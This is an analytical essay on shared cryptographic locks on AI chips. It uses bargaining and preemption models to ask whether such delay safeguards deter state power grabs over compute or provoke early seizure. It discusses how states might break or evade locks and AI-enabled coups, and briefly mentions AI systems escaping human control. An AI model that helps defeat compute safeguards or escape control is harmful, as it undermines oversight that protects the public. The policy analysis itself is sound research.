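# Delay safeguards on AI compute: when they provoke early seizure and crisis instability

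## What a lock on AI compute delays, and how delay could backfire

AI compute is the specialised chips and data centres that companies and governments use to train and run advanced AI systems. Since at least 2024, researchers have proposed locks that would stop any one state from using these chips alone for certain kinds of work. Several states or international bodies, the keyholders, would each hold a cryptographic key, and the chips would run sensitive work only while enough keyholders kept approving it. A government with the chips on its own soil might eventually break the lock or build chips without one, but that would take time, which others could use to respond. A lock meant to give others that time is a delay safeguard.

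A lock could backfire if governments anticipated the delay and acted before it took effect, or acted rashly when it constrained them during a confrontation. No state has ever been subject to such a lock, so evidence about how states would behave comes from formal models and from analogies with nuclear history, coups, financial markets and laboratory experiments.

### Why compute matters to a power grab

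A power grab is an attempt by a leader, faction or state to gain illegitimate and lasting control over a country or over other countries. Power grabs have always needed many people's cooperation, because soldiers can refuse orders and civil servants can stall. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this check. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person, or give only a small circle access to systems that surpass top human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and cyber attack. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of such a system, if each copy used computation as efficiently as a human brain. Each copy might do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day.

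Every copy of an AI system needs chips to run on, so whoever holds the chips decides how many copies work and for whom. The same reasoning extends to states. Forethought suggests that very fast AI progress could give one country extreme dominance over the rest. The argument assumes AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025, when Forethought published it, and the estimate of the number of copies is rough.

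Compute is also easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, note that people can share data, algorithms and trained models freely, but chips are physical objects. Large clusters draw enough power for outsiders to detect them, sellers can exclude buyers, regulators can count computing capacity, and a few firms dominate key steps of production. These properties make a lock conceivable, but they also make it conceivable that a government could seize compute by sending troops to a data centre.

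### Why states might share the keys

A single keyholder could shut down everyone else's AI industry. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, expects many states to find this unacceptable and considers the main objection to remote disablement political rather than technical. The proposed solution is to share the keys.

Work on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", a design that encloses each AI chip with a second processor that checks what the chip does, gives the fullest account of why states would agree to such a lock. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a mutual veto in which each bloc of states can disable much of the others' AI compute by withholding operating licences. States would seldom use the veto, but it would give a lagging state bargaining power, because the leader would have a reason to slow down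 or share technology. The leader would also benefit, because its rivals would have less reason to attack it out of fear of what its AI might become.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concedes that this bargain is lopsided, because a state poised to pull ahead would give up a very large advantage. That state might prefer to promise only that its AI will not threaten others' security, but outsiders would struggle to verify this. A state can therefore join a shared lock and later have strong reasons to want to leave it.

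### How a shared lock would work

In a data centre in a country that has joined the scheme, each chip would contain, or sit beside, a protected component that can check digital signatures. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a simple version of the check. A licence is a signed message that allows a chip a set amount of work, and the chip counts the work it has done. When the chip starts up or uses up its allowance, it searches its memory for an unused licence with a valid signature, and halts if it finds none.

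Without a renewed licence, the chip stops by default. A stop command would be weaker, because the owner of a data centre controls what information reaches the chips and could block the command. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) therefore call a time-limited licence the only reliable kind of remote off-switch in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) applies the same logic to chips that an owner has shielded and disconnected in an unknown place. Its design spreads thousands of small security circuits across each chip, and each circuit enables its part of the chip only if it has recently received authorisation.

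Under shared control, the chip also checks that enough keyholders have signed a licence before accepting it. Cryptographers call this a *k*-of-*n* rule, where *n* is the number of keyholders and *k* is the number of signatures the chip requires. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes such a rule for changes to what the chips permit, so that no party can impose restrictions alone. Petrie and colleagues suggest that licences could likewise require signatures from all, or a majority, of a set of governments.

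If *k* of *n* keyholders must sign to keep the chips running, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can stop the chips by refusing. With five keyholders and a threshold of three, three refusals stop the chips, and a defiant state that holds one key needs two more keys, through persuasion or theft, to keep its chips running. With a threshold of five, every keyholder has a veto, so one hostile government could halt everyone's chips, as could one that merely failed to answer.

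Proposals differ on what happens if the signatures do not arrive. The chips may stop altogether. Petrie and colleagues also describe a "baseline ruleset", which protects chip owners by guaranteeing a minimum level of use that keyholders cannot withdraw, such as work on small clusters or with models that the authorities have already approved as safe. Ansari reports a third variant, from the research organisation RAND, in which chips drop to 1% of their normal performance when the licence expires. If output falls in proportion, a computation that used to take one day would take a hundred, unless the state can bring in more chips to compensate.

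### What exists and what is still research

Nobody has built a shared lock. Ansari's April 2026 review rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Control of training runs by several parties gets the lowest rating. It has no prototype, and its designers have yet to settle who the signatories should be, how to manage the keys, or what should happen when a signatory does not respond. Hardware off-switches are rated one step higher, as technically plausible but without a working prototype. Ansari relied on published documents, so undisclosed work could be further along, and took the more cautious reading where the documents disagreed.

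Some parts of such a lock are already on the market. Nvidia's H100 chip has cryptographic keys fused in at manufacture and verifies its own basic software at start-up, and Intel has sold a product that switches chip features on and off by licence. These are still far from a lock that could withstand a government with physical access to the chips. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that it would take about four more years for enough of the new chips to be in use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If serious work had begun when Ansari wrote, the lock would have covered enough chips between late 2031 and spring 2034, and negotiations over the keys could delay this further.

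Research from the summer of 2026 does little to shorten that wait. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) note that enforcement mechanisms remain largely policy proposals, and they propose a design for slowing a chip by degrees instead of shutting it down. They cut performance on some AI workloads by up to 80%, at which point a day's work would take five days, by restricting parts of the chip's memory system to an eighth of their normal resources. They simulated an older Nvidia chip to get these results, and their main concern was AI systems that escape human control.

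So far, governments and firms have focused on tracking AI chips. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to run software that verifies which chips they have and where. The tool covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. In the US Congress, the Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that the act's backers had won approval to attach it to the annual defence bill, which still had to pass.

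Tracking shows a government where a chip is, but the act would give no power to disable a chip found in the wrong place, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) notes. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the act, told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that he promised a bill on operating licences for the new year. Even a licensing law would most naturally make the United States the sole keyholder, and shared control would also need a treaty.

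### The time a lock has to buy

An open attempt to use locked compute for a power grab would pass through four stages.

1. Decision: a leader resolves to defy the other keyholders and begins to prepare.
2. Seizure: the leader's forces or officials take physical or legal control of the compute, or of the keys, against the will of other keyholders.
3. Unlocking: technicians break the lock, or the state replaces the locked chips with chips that have none.
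4. Dangerous use: the state runs the forbidden work for long enough to gain a decisive advantage.

The response time, *R*, is how long after the seizure other actors need to notice it and respond effectively. *D* is the delay between seizure and unlocking, and *U* is the time between unlocking and the decisive advantage. The others act in time if *R* is less than *D* + *U*. Without a lock, *R* would have to be less than *U*.

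Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state needs 30 days of unrestricted computing to gain its advantage and that the others need 90 days to respond. If a lock holds for 20 days, the others are still 40 days too late. The lock would have to hold for more than 60 days to change the outcome. If the others could respond within 25 days, they would not need the lock. A delay therefore helps only if it gives others enough time to respond when they would otherwise be too late. Nobody has measured *D* for a shared lock, because none exists.

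Real attempts could depart from this sequence. Seized chips would keep running until their current licences ran out, so they might be used dangerously before anyone unlocked them. A state might also start making unlocked chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* predicts that this would be gradual enough to give others "a chance to react", and notes that no single state had a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips in 2025. It describes a more troubling case in which a state secretly finds a flaw and can unlock a very large number of chips at once. Unlocking then comes before open seizure, *D* shrinks to almost nothing, and other states may still believe they have months. Even suspecting such a flaw could push them into drastic action.

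### How delay could backfire

Delay could backfire in three ways. A leader who expects the lock to work may seize the compute early, before enough chips carry the lock. In an acute crisis, each side may race to unlock its chips because it fears that the other will withhold signatures or break the lock first. A state that distrusts the keyholders may secretly build or stockpile compute outside the lock, where the delay doesn't apply.

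These dangers involve two motives for acting early. Preemption means acting first because the other side seems about to act, as when a government storms the data centres tonight because it believes its rival will cut off the licences tomorrow. Preventive action means acting now because one's position will be worse later, such as when a government seizes the data centres this year, with no confrontation in sight, because next year's chips will carry the lock. Early seizure is mostly preventive, while a race to unlock is mostly preemptive.

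Writers on AI often use "preempt" for both preemption and prevention. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that states may act to "preempt" a rival's runaway AI progress, and also that a state with a strong army and weak AI may feel pressed to use its military advantage while it lasts. The second motive is preventive. The difference matters for remedies, because a hotline or a pause in licence decisions might calm a government that fears an attack tomorrow but would not help one that correctly expects to be weaker in five years.

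Debate over delay also tends to conflate how often people attempt seizure with how much harm each attempt does. The claim that a lock deters seizure is about frequency, while the claim that it gives defenders time to respond is about harm per attempt. Either claim can be true without the other. Expected harm per year is roughly the yearly chance of an attempt multiplied by the average harm of one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lock raises the yearly chance from 2% to 5%. Expected harm still falls if the average attempt does less than 40% as much harm as before, and rises if it does more.

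The harm from an attempted seizure includes any harm caused by the response. If the other parties respond by bombing data centres, a failed power grab could kill more people than a quick, successful one. A lock might also deter careless or half-committed leaders, so that the remaining attempts came mostly from those who had prepared longest and hidden most. Attempts could then become rarer but more harmful on average.

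## The case that delay makes seizure less attractive

A leader who seizes locked data centres faces the consequences at once but benefits only later. The other keyholders learn of the seizure before the chips can do the work that would make it worthwhile. They can then stop signing licences, cut off the supply of new chips, impose sanctions or speed up their own AI programmes. A leader who expects these responses has less reason to seize the data centres.

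The delay deters seizure only if the leader believes that the lock will hold long enough for the others to respond and that they will use the time. A two-month lock would not deter the leader if the keyholders seemed likely to spend those two months arguing over whether a seizure had happened.

### When an agreement holds

Onni Aarne and James Petrie quantify a version of this argument in an appendix to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. In their model, two rival states or blocs have agreed to limit AI development, and each can either keep to the agreement or secretly break it. Once one side detects a violation, it abandons the agreement too, and both race for the most powerful AI. Because the model concerns secret cheating, it applies somewhat less directly to an open seizure of compute.

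- U(W) is the value to a state of winning the race, which means gaining a decisive technological lead without a catastrophe. The value of life under the agreement is set at 1, so a U(W) of 2 means that a state values winning twice as highly as the agreement.
- P(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe for both sides, through a great-power war, catastrophic misuse of AI or loss of control over AI systems.
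- P(W|D) is the probability that a state wins the race if it was the first to defect and the race does not end in catastrophe. The letters here stand for utility and defection, and have nothing to do with the times *U* and *D* used earlier.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both valued at 0, and staying in the agreement is valued at 1. A state that defects first therefore has an expected value of U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D), and the agreement holds if this is less than 1.

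Aarne and Petrie take U(W) as 1.5 and P(doom) as 0.1. The agreement then holds as long as P(W|D) is below 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74. A state would therefore need odds of winning of almost three to one for defection to be worthwhile.

| First defector's chance of winning | What it can expect | What its rival can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| 74% | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 90% | 1.215 | 0.135 |

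With even odds, the defector gives up something worth 1 for a gamble worth 0.675. With odds of 90%, the gamble is worth about 1.2, so defecting is the better choice. The case for delay is that a lock lowers a state's odds towards those in the top row, because a rival with time to respond can make up most of the head start.

Aarne and Petrie base their P(doom) of 0.1 on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They reason that the risk would be higher without international coordination. Halving P(doom) to 0.05 lowers the threshold only from 0.74 to 0.70, so the result does not depend much on this estimate.

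The threshold depends much more on U(W). The value of 1.5 is a compromise between states that are content with what they have, for which U(W) would be close to 1, and states that value every additional resource equally, for which it would be between 2 and 10. At a U(W) of 2, the threshold falls to 0.56, barely better than even odds. P(doom) would have to rise to about a third to restore the threshold to its previous value.

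This is a problem for the case for delay, because a leader contemplating a power grab probably values dominance more than most leaders do. For a leader with a U(W) of 3, defection at even odds is worth 1.35. To deter that leader, a lock would have to cut the chance of winning to below 37%, so removing the head start would not be enough. The other states would have to turn the delay into an advantage of their own, for instance by combining their compute, and a two-player model cannot show whether they would.

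### Verification or enforced rules

A lock is one of two ways to hold states to an agreement. It enforces the rules by making the chips refuse forbidden work, and nobody can change those rules without the other parties' approval. The other way is verification alone, in which the chips produce trustworthy records of their use but don't block anything.

Enforced rules look safer than verification. They keep working on chips that a government has smuggled out of inspectors' reach, and no state can abandon them overnight. Verification leaves every state with a large stock of unrestricted chips, which all of them could start using for forbidden work the day the agreement collapsed. Aarne and Petrie warn that the resulting race could be extremely fast and dangerous.

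Yet they conclude that verification would probably be more stable than enforced rules. Under verification, a state that catches a rival cheating can respond immediately because its own chips are also unrestricted, so the cheat gains little and P(W|D) stays near 0.5. Under enforced rules, a state that has secretly found a way around the lock can build up a lead while its rivals, still locked, have to find their own way around it or agree to lift the rules. P(W|D) is then higher, and defection is more tempting.

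A lock meant to delay a defector can end up delaying everyone else. How much harm this does depends on how states break the lock. If a state has to unlock chips one at a time, it can only do so slowly and on a limited scale. A flaw that unlocked very many chips at once could give the state that found it a huge lead, and Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone might stop some states from signing up to enforced rules.

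They make an exception for a state that could gain a decisive advantage by breaking the rules only briefly, because detection would come too late and only a lock would help. With near-real-time verification, the state might have to gain that advantage within hours, which they did not find particularly plausible in April 2025. That judgement would have to change if AI could be converted into power more quickly.

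Verification may make defection rarer, because states gain less from it, but make each collapse worse, because so much unrestricted compute is available. Enforced rules may do the opposite. The stability condition measures only the temptation to defect, so it doesn't show which regime would do less harm overall.

### A veto as bargaining power

Shared control of the keys delays a defector and also gives lagging states bargaining power, because each party can veto operating licences. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents such licences as a pause button that works even after the chips are sold, but cautions that firmware versions could be vulnerable to tampering by highly resourced actors. Aarne and Petrie also describe a narrower veto, covering only training runs that push the frontier or much larger deployments of existing models. It would disrupt ordinary business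 less but be harder to build.

Either veto would give a lagging state an alternative to attacking the leader's data centres. The threat of such attacks is central to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the deterrence scheme that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed. Aarne and Petrie call the veto a less explosive variant of that idea, "both literally and figuratively".

The idea has since appeared in the literature on treaties. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) describes a scenario in which the signatories hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. Finke considers this the more favourable case and hopes for it, but assumes for the rest of the analysis that no such power exists. Under that assumption, great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, and the threshold for violating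 the agreement would be low.

Giving every participating state the power to halt AI development makes it hard for a few large states to shield a dangerous project. It also gives every participant a means of extortion. A signature threshold well below the number of keyholders would reduce the risk of extortion, because several states would have to withhold their signatures to stop the chips.

A veto is most useful to lagging states if they don't demand too much with it, because the concessions they extract make the leading state more willing to defect. In the stability model, if concessions reduce the agreement's value to the leader from 1 to 0.8 and the other numbers stay the same, the leader's threshold for defecting falls from 0.74 to 0.59. Concessions to the leader make it more willing to stay, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that a lagging state could offer some to persuade a leader to join.

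A state that had secretly freed its own chips from the approval requirement could also misuse its veto. If chips shut down when approval doesn't arrive, that state could add to its lead by refusing to approve updates for everyone else's.

### What the model leaves out

States in the model either cooperate or defect, but real states would have many options in between, such as refusing an inspection or quietly researching ways to defeat the lock without using them. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this and expect that an agreement's survival would depend in practice on how well states handled such cases. This limitation of the model matters particularly for a lock, because a state could spend years preparing to defeat it while obeying every rule on what its chips may run.

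States could also leave a treaty openly. Finke recommends allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest-built frontier data centre took to construct. Like a technical lock, the notice period would give others time to prepare. It would also give a dissatisfied government an alternative to seizing the chips, although a leader bent on a power grab would be unlikely to give notice.

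The model's payoffs are also crude, because it gives losing a race to a rival and being destroyed the same value of 0, although most governments would rather lose. If losing were worth 0.3, an invented figure, the threshold for P(W|D) would fall from 0.74 to 0.68. Aarne and Petrie accept that a more realistic value would make defection somewhat more tempting.

A more serious problem is that the payoffs never change. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind, and finds that the time available to respond to cheating shrinks as the pause goes on. At the start, a follower that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. Because both countries keep adding chips during the pause, after two years it would need only 5.7 months, even though the visible gap had not changed.

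Gan then asks whether monitoring good enough to deter cheating would cost less than each country gains from the pause. In the main example, it does until about month 19 of the pause, when the response window falls below 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about month 32, and doubling it rules out the agreement from the start. These dates depend on illustrative payoffs, and Gan says no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control. The direction of the effect is more robust, and it suggests that P(W|D) would rise gradually even while both sides kept the agreement.

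Gan's model does not include a lock, but it shows what a lock would have to do. If breaking the lock took a cheating country two months, and monitors could detect the attempt, its rival would have about two more months to respond. If the rival also needed two months to free its own chips, it would gain nothing. The worst case is a secret escape, in which the lock delays only the rival. In Gan's example, a two-month delay in the rival's response ends the workable period at about month 11 instead of month 19.

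In this model, an agreement can also deter cheating without being likely to stop it. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to make cheating not worth the risk. But a country that cheated anyway, through misjudgement or desperation, would succeed 68% of the time.

The two models differ on how the risk of catastrophe affects stability. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a higher P(doom) always makes an agreement more stable because it makes racing less attractive. But they assume that the side that was cheated will always respond by racing, while Gan lets that side choose. In Gan's model, when a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating, so its threat to respond isn't credible and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have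 made a race more survivable. A lock that gives the other parties time to respond has the same weakness if they are too frightened to use that time.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build human-level AI in which states have no retaliation to fear and a state that waits does nothing to reduce the chance of disaster. In this model, the severity of the disaster does not affect when a state decides to move. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, the prospect of retaliation means that a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. The paper's result only partly contradicts the stability model, because Aarne and Petrie start from a working agreement, in which restraint on both sides does reduce the risk. Fear of catastrophe can keep both sides in an agreement while each trusts the other to comply, but it may do little once that trust is gone.

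The stability condition does not account for such distrust, because it covers only whether a state would defect if it were sure that its rival would not. Suppose that the first to defect would win 70% of the time. Defecting is then worth 0.945, so the agreement meets the condition. But a state that keeps to the agreement while its rival defects can expect only 0.405, and if both defect at once with even odds, each can expect 0.675. On these numbers, a state does better to defect once it thinks its rival is more than about 17% likely to defect.

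That figure is very sensitive to the advantage of moving first. If the first to defect would win 60% of the time, defecting would make sense only if the state put the chance of betrayal above 58%. If the first to defect had only even odds of winning, no amount of suspicion would make defecting the better choice. A lock that removed the first mover's advantage would therefore also remove the reason for fear, but one that left a modest advantage could pass the stability test and still fail between rivals who distrusted each other.

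## The case that an approaching lock provokes early seizure

A leader who expects a lock on the state's AI chips might seize the data centres before it takes effect. The state would know well in advance that it was going to lose some of its power over its own compute, because the lock would take years to build and install, and governments would struggle to keep negotiations over the keys secret. Once the lock covers the chips, it may instead deter the same leader from seizing them.

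### Promises that nobody can enforce

Instead of seizing the compute, the state could make a deal with the other keyholders. A fight would harm everyone, so there should be terms that both sides prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when such terms exist. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a deal would leave both sides better off, but one of them will later have a reason to break it and nobody can stop them.

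In Fearon's model of preventive war, a rising state makes a demand in each period, and a declining state either accepts or fights. Each side knows how strong the other is now and will be later, and neither misreads the other's motives. The rising state would like to promise that its demands will stay modest, but once it is stronger, its best choice will be to demand as much as its rival will concede without a fight. The declining state foresees this and attacks now if it expects its loss of power to be large relative to the harm it would suffer in a war.

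The declining state may have reason to attack even if it doesn't expect to be attacked because, in Fearon's words, "it fears the peace it will have to accept" after its rival has grown stronger. He reads the war over Kuwait as an attempt to stop Iraq from gaining leverage over countries that relied on its oil, since an Iraqi invasion of the United States was never likely. Compute licences could give keyholders similar leverage over a state whose chips stop without their signatures. The keyholders might ask for a trade concession at one renewal and a military one at the next, and the state would find it hard to refuse.

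Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how much the side that will be stronger later can credibly offer. It can hand over everything available today, but it can promise only the part of tomorrow's benefits that it could not win by force, because nobody would believe that it would settle for less than it could win. If the total is less than the other side could win by fighting now, the other side fights. Bargaining therefore breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides save by keeping the peace.

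For very patient states, Powell's condition for war becomes Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the fall in the declining side's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction of the stakes that fighting destroys. If fighting destroys a fifth of the stakes, the chance of winning has to fall by more than 25 percentage points to cause a war. Suppose a lock would cut a state's chance of a successful seizure from 60% to 30%. By this formula, the state would seize early if doing so destroyed less than about 23% of the stakes.

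Seizing compute might destroy less than a war would. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's ostensibly harmless AI work. But a government could seize data centres on its own soil without attacking anyone, perhaps with only a decree and some police. The consequences would then depend mostly on how the other keyholders respond.

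### An announced lock in numbers

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a state can seize compute now or later. A successful seizure is worth 10, a failed one is worth −10, and the status quo is worth 1. Seizing now would succeed with a probability of 0.6, so its expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

Without a lock, there is a 50% chance that the state's probability of success later rises to 0.8, which would make seizing then worth 6. Otherwise the opportunity passes and the state keeps the status quo, worth 1. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5, so the state waits.

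Now suppose the keyholders announce a lock that will take effect before the state's second opportunity and cut the state's chance of success to 0.3. A later seizure would be worth −4, so the state would not attempt one, and waiting is worth only 1, the value of the status quo. Seizing now is still worth 2, so the state seizes now. If the lock had been in place from the start, the state's chance of success would have been 0.3 at the first opportunity too, and it would not have seized the compute.

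| Situation | What the state does | Chance of a successful seizure | Chance of a failed seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lock | Waits, and seizes if its odds improve | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Lock announced | Seizes now | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Lock in place | Does not seize | 0 | 0 |

Announcing the lock makes a successful seizure 1.5 times as likely and a failed one four times as likely, although the state is no more ambitious than before. It had been waiting for better odds, and the approaching lock removed that prospect. The danger therefore lies between the announcement and the lock taking effect.

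An announced lock could still do less harm than no lock. A state that seized compute now would have to use today's AI, which would presumably give it less power than later systems would. If a successful seizure now did less than two-thirds of the harm of a later one, the announcement would reduce the expected harm from successful seizures, though harm from the extra failed attempts would offset some of that reduction.

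The lock would also restrain later leaders. Suppose that without a lock, a second leader eventually faced the same choice with the same odds. The chance that at least one of the two succeeded would be 1 − 0.6², or 64%, already higher than the 60% under an announced lock. Over a long enough period, the lock is worth having even if it provokes the first leader.

### What the example depends on

The state in the example is already close to acting. With these payoffs, seizing now beats the status quo only if the probability of success is above 0.55. At 0.5, seizing has an expected value of zero, so announcing a lock would not provoke it. The state would also not seize if the loss from failure were more than 12.5 instead of 10. An announcement is therefore most dangerous when a state could probably succeed today but is waiting for better odds.

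The argument also assumes that compute seized today is worth almost as much as compute seized later. If a successful seizure now were worth 8 instead of 10, the gamble would be worth 0.8, and the state would prefer the status quo. This assumption could easily be false, because seized chips age, a state that seizes them may lose access to new ones, and the AI systems that run on them may not yet be able to give it lasting control. On this reasoning, it is safer to announce a lock while AI is still too weak to make a seizure worthwhile.

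The example also needs waiting to carry a real risk that the state's chance never comes. If its odds stayed at 0.6 when they failed to improve, the state would seize later in any case, and its overall chance of success without a lock would be 0.7. The announcement would then lower the chance of a successful seizure. With the original assumption that the opportunity otherwise passes, the result depends on how likely the state's odds are to improve:

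- Below 20%, the state seizes now whether or not anyone announces a lock.
- Between 20% and 75%, the announcement makes a successful seizure more likely.
- Above 75%, the announcement makes a successful seizure less likely, because the state would probably have succeeded later.

The belief that lets a lock deter leaders also gives them a reason to act before it arrives. Suppose the state thinks the lock may never work, and expects to find out before its second opportunity to seize. Waiting is worth 1 if the lock works and 3.5 if it doesn't, so the state seizes now only if it thinks the lock is more than 60% likely to work.

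A weaker lock might avoid the problem. If it cut the state's improved odds only from 0.8 to 0.7, waiting would still be worth 2.5. The state would wait, and its overall chance of success would fall from 0.4 to 0.35. The lock would provoke early seizure only if it pushed the improved odds below 0.65. This assumes the leader calculates this way, which only historical and experimental evidence can test.

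### When a rival might move first

In the example, one state decides alone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* adds a rival in its model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can. The model includes no lock and no seizure of compute, so it applies to this case only by analogy.

Two identical states, both indifferent to risk as such, can each deploy AGI at a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and yields a value *V*. The state that deployed it keeps most of this value and the other gets a share *S*, which the paper expects to be close to zero. With probability 1 − *π* the system causes a catastrophe that costs each state *D*. The expected payoffs are:

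- for the leader, (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- for the follower, *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. The state therefore prefers to lead whenever *V* exceeds *I* ÷ ((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however large *D* is. But deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) ÷ ((1 − *S*)*π*). The paper calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", because a state in that range deploys even though it expects a net loss.

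Suppose that *I* is 1, *π* is 0.8, *S* is 0 and *D* is 20. A state prefers leading to following once *V* passes 1.25, but deployment is worthwhile in itself only when *V* is above 6.25. If *V* is 5, the leader expects to lose 1 and the follower expects to lose 4, so each state would rather lead. Doubling *D* to 40 raises the upper threshold to 11.25 and leaves the lower one at 1.25, so a worse catastrophe widens the range of *V* in which states race against their own interests.

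A nuclear standoff has a different first-mover threshold because a state that waits can expect to survive. The paper gives waiting a value of 0 and uses *π* for the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy. A state then strikes only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) ÷ *π*. With the same numbers, the threshold is 6.25 and rises to 11.25 when *D* doubles.

The result for the AGI race depends on the assumption that if one state waits, the other will deploy. The paper contrasts this result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose whether to race at all. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm from unsafe AI is greater than the advantage of moving first.

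A lock that covered both states would make waiting safer, as in the nuclear case, because neither could quickly exploit the other's restraint. But until the lock took effect, waiting would be no safer, because each state could suspect the other of planning a last-minute seizure.

The model shows that a state convinced that its rival is about to move may ignore even an enormous shared risk, but it cannot show that a deadline makes states move sooner. The announced-lock example depends on the value of the option to wait, which the paper leaves for later research to estimate. Although the model comes from the theory of real options, which studies when to make an irreversible investment under uncertainty, its thresholds compare payoffs at a single moment.

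Better information about the rival would only partly help. According to the paper, reliable monitoring should calm both states while neither is close to deploying AGI, because each can see that it has time. Once monitoring shows that one state is nearly ready, the other may rush out an unsafe system. A published timetable for a lock could similarly reassure states while the date is distant and alarm them as it approaches.

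### Paying a state to wait

The main reply to this case is that a bargain could make waiting worthwhile. In the announced-lock example, seizing now is worth 2 to the state and waiting is worth 1, so a benefit worth more than 1 that the state received only by waiting would make waiting the better choice. The other keyholders could offer guaranteed access to compute, a share of AI revenues or help with security. They would probably gain far more than they gave up, since they would avoid a 60% chance of a successful seizure.

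The timing of the payments is harder to get right. A gift made today would not remove the state's reason to seize the compute, because the state could keep the gift and seize anyway. Regular payments that stop upon a seizure could keep the state waiting for a while, but on the last day before the lock took effect it would face the original choice. Payments that start after that day would work only if the state trusted the keyholders to make them when it could no longer threaten much in return. If the state saw a 25% chance that they would pay, they would have to promise more than four times what it would gain by seizing rather than waiting, and a larger promise would give them more to gain by breaking it.

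Advanced AI could make such promises even less believable. *Will Competition over Advanced AI Lead to War*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to a state that gains a decisive strategic advantage, so that outsiders can no longer meaningfully constrain it. Such a state could break any earlier promise without fear of punishment. The post suggests that rivals might accept another country's superintelligence if that country could guarantee not to use it against them.

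Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could offer such a guarantee. They identify a "power shift" problem, where penalties that look large today may seem trivial to a country that has become far more powerful, and a "type shift" problem, where a government's intentions may change when new leaders arrive or when dominance comes within reach. A public promise is credible only if even an aggressive government would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Keyholders would have the same difficulty reassuring a state whose chips they were about to lock, because the governments that sign the first licences may no longer be in power when the state asks for later ones.

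*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes that the winner of the AGI race share the prize. With the illustrative numbers above, eliminating the suicide region would require giving the follower about 44% of the value. A treaty would have to make the winner give up nearly half its prize just when it had gained the power to refuse, and Fearon's model suggests that nobody would believe such a promise. The paper also proposes a deposit that a state would forfeit if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. A deposit requires less trust because the state pays in advance, but to remove the problem completely it would have to be twice each state's loss from the catastrophe. The paper acknowledges that no state could pay that much, although a smaller deposit would still help.

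Fearon's remedy is for the rising state to transfer some of its sources of power. A rising state may gain by limiting its own strength if this saves it from attack, and Fearon interprets the old European practice of territorial "compensation" this way. A power that gained land was expected to let others make gains too, which reduced their reason to attack it. The equivalent for compute would be leverage that a state kept after the lock took hold, such as a key to the other parties' chips.

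Reassurance may not have to be perfect. Patell and Guest point out that a rival might doubt that decisive dominance is possible, that the United States will achieve it, or that it would use it to destroy other countries. Modest reassurances could then be enough to keep the rival from attacking, and they would have to last only until the balance of power changed again. A state facing a lock would also be unsure whether the lock will arrive on time and work, and how harshly the keyholders will use it.

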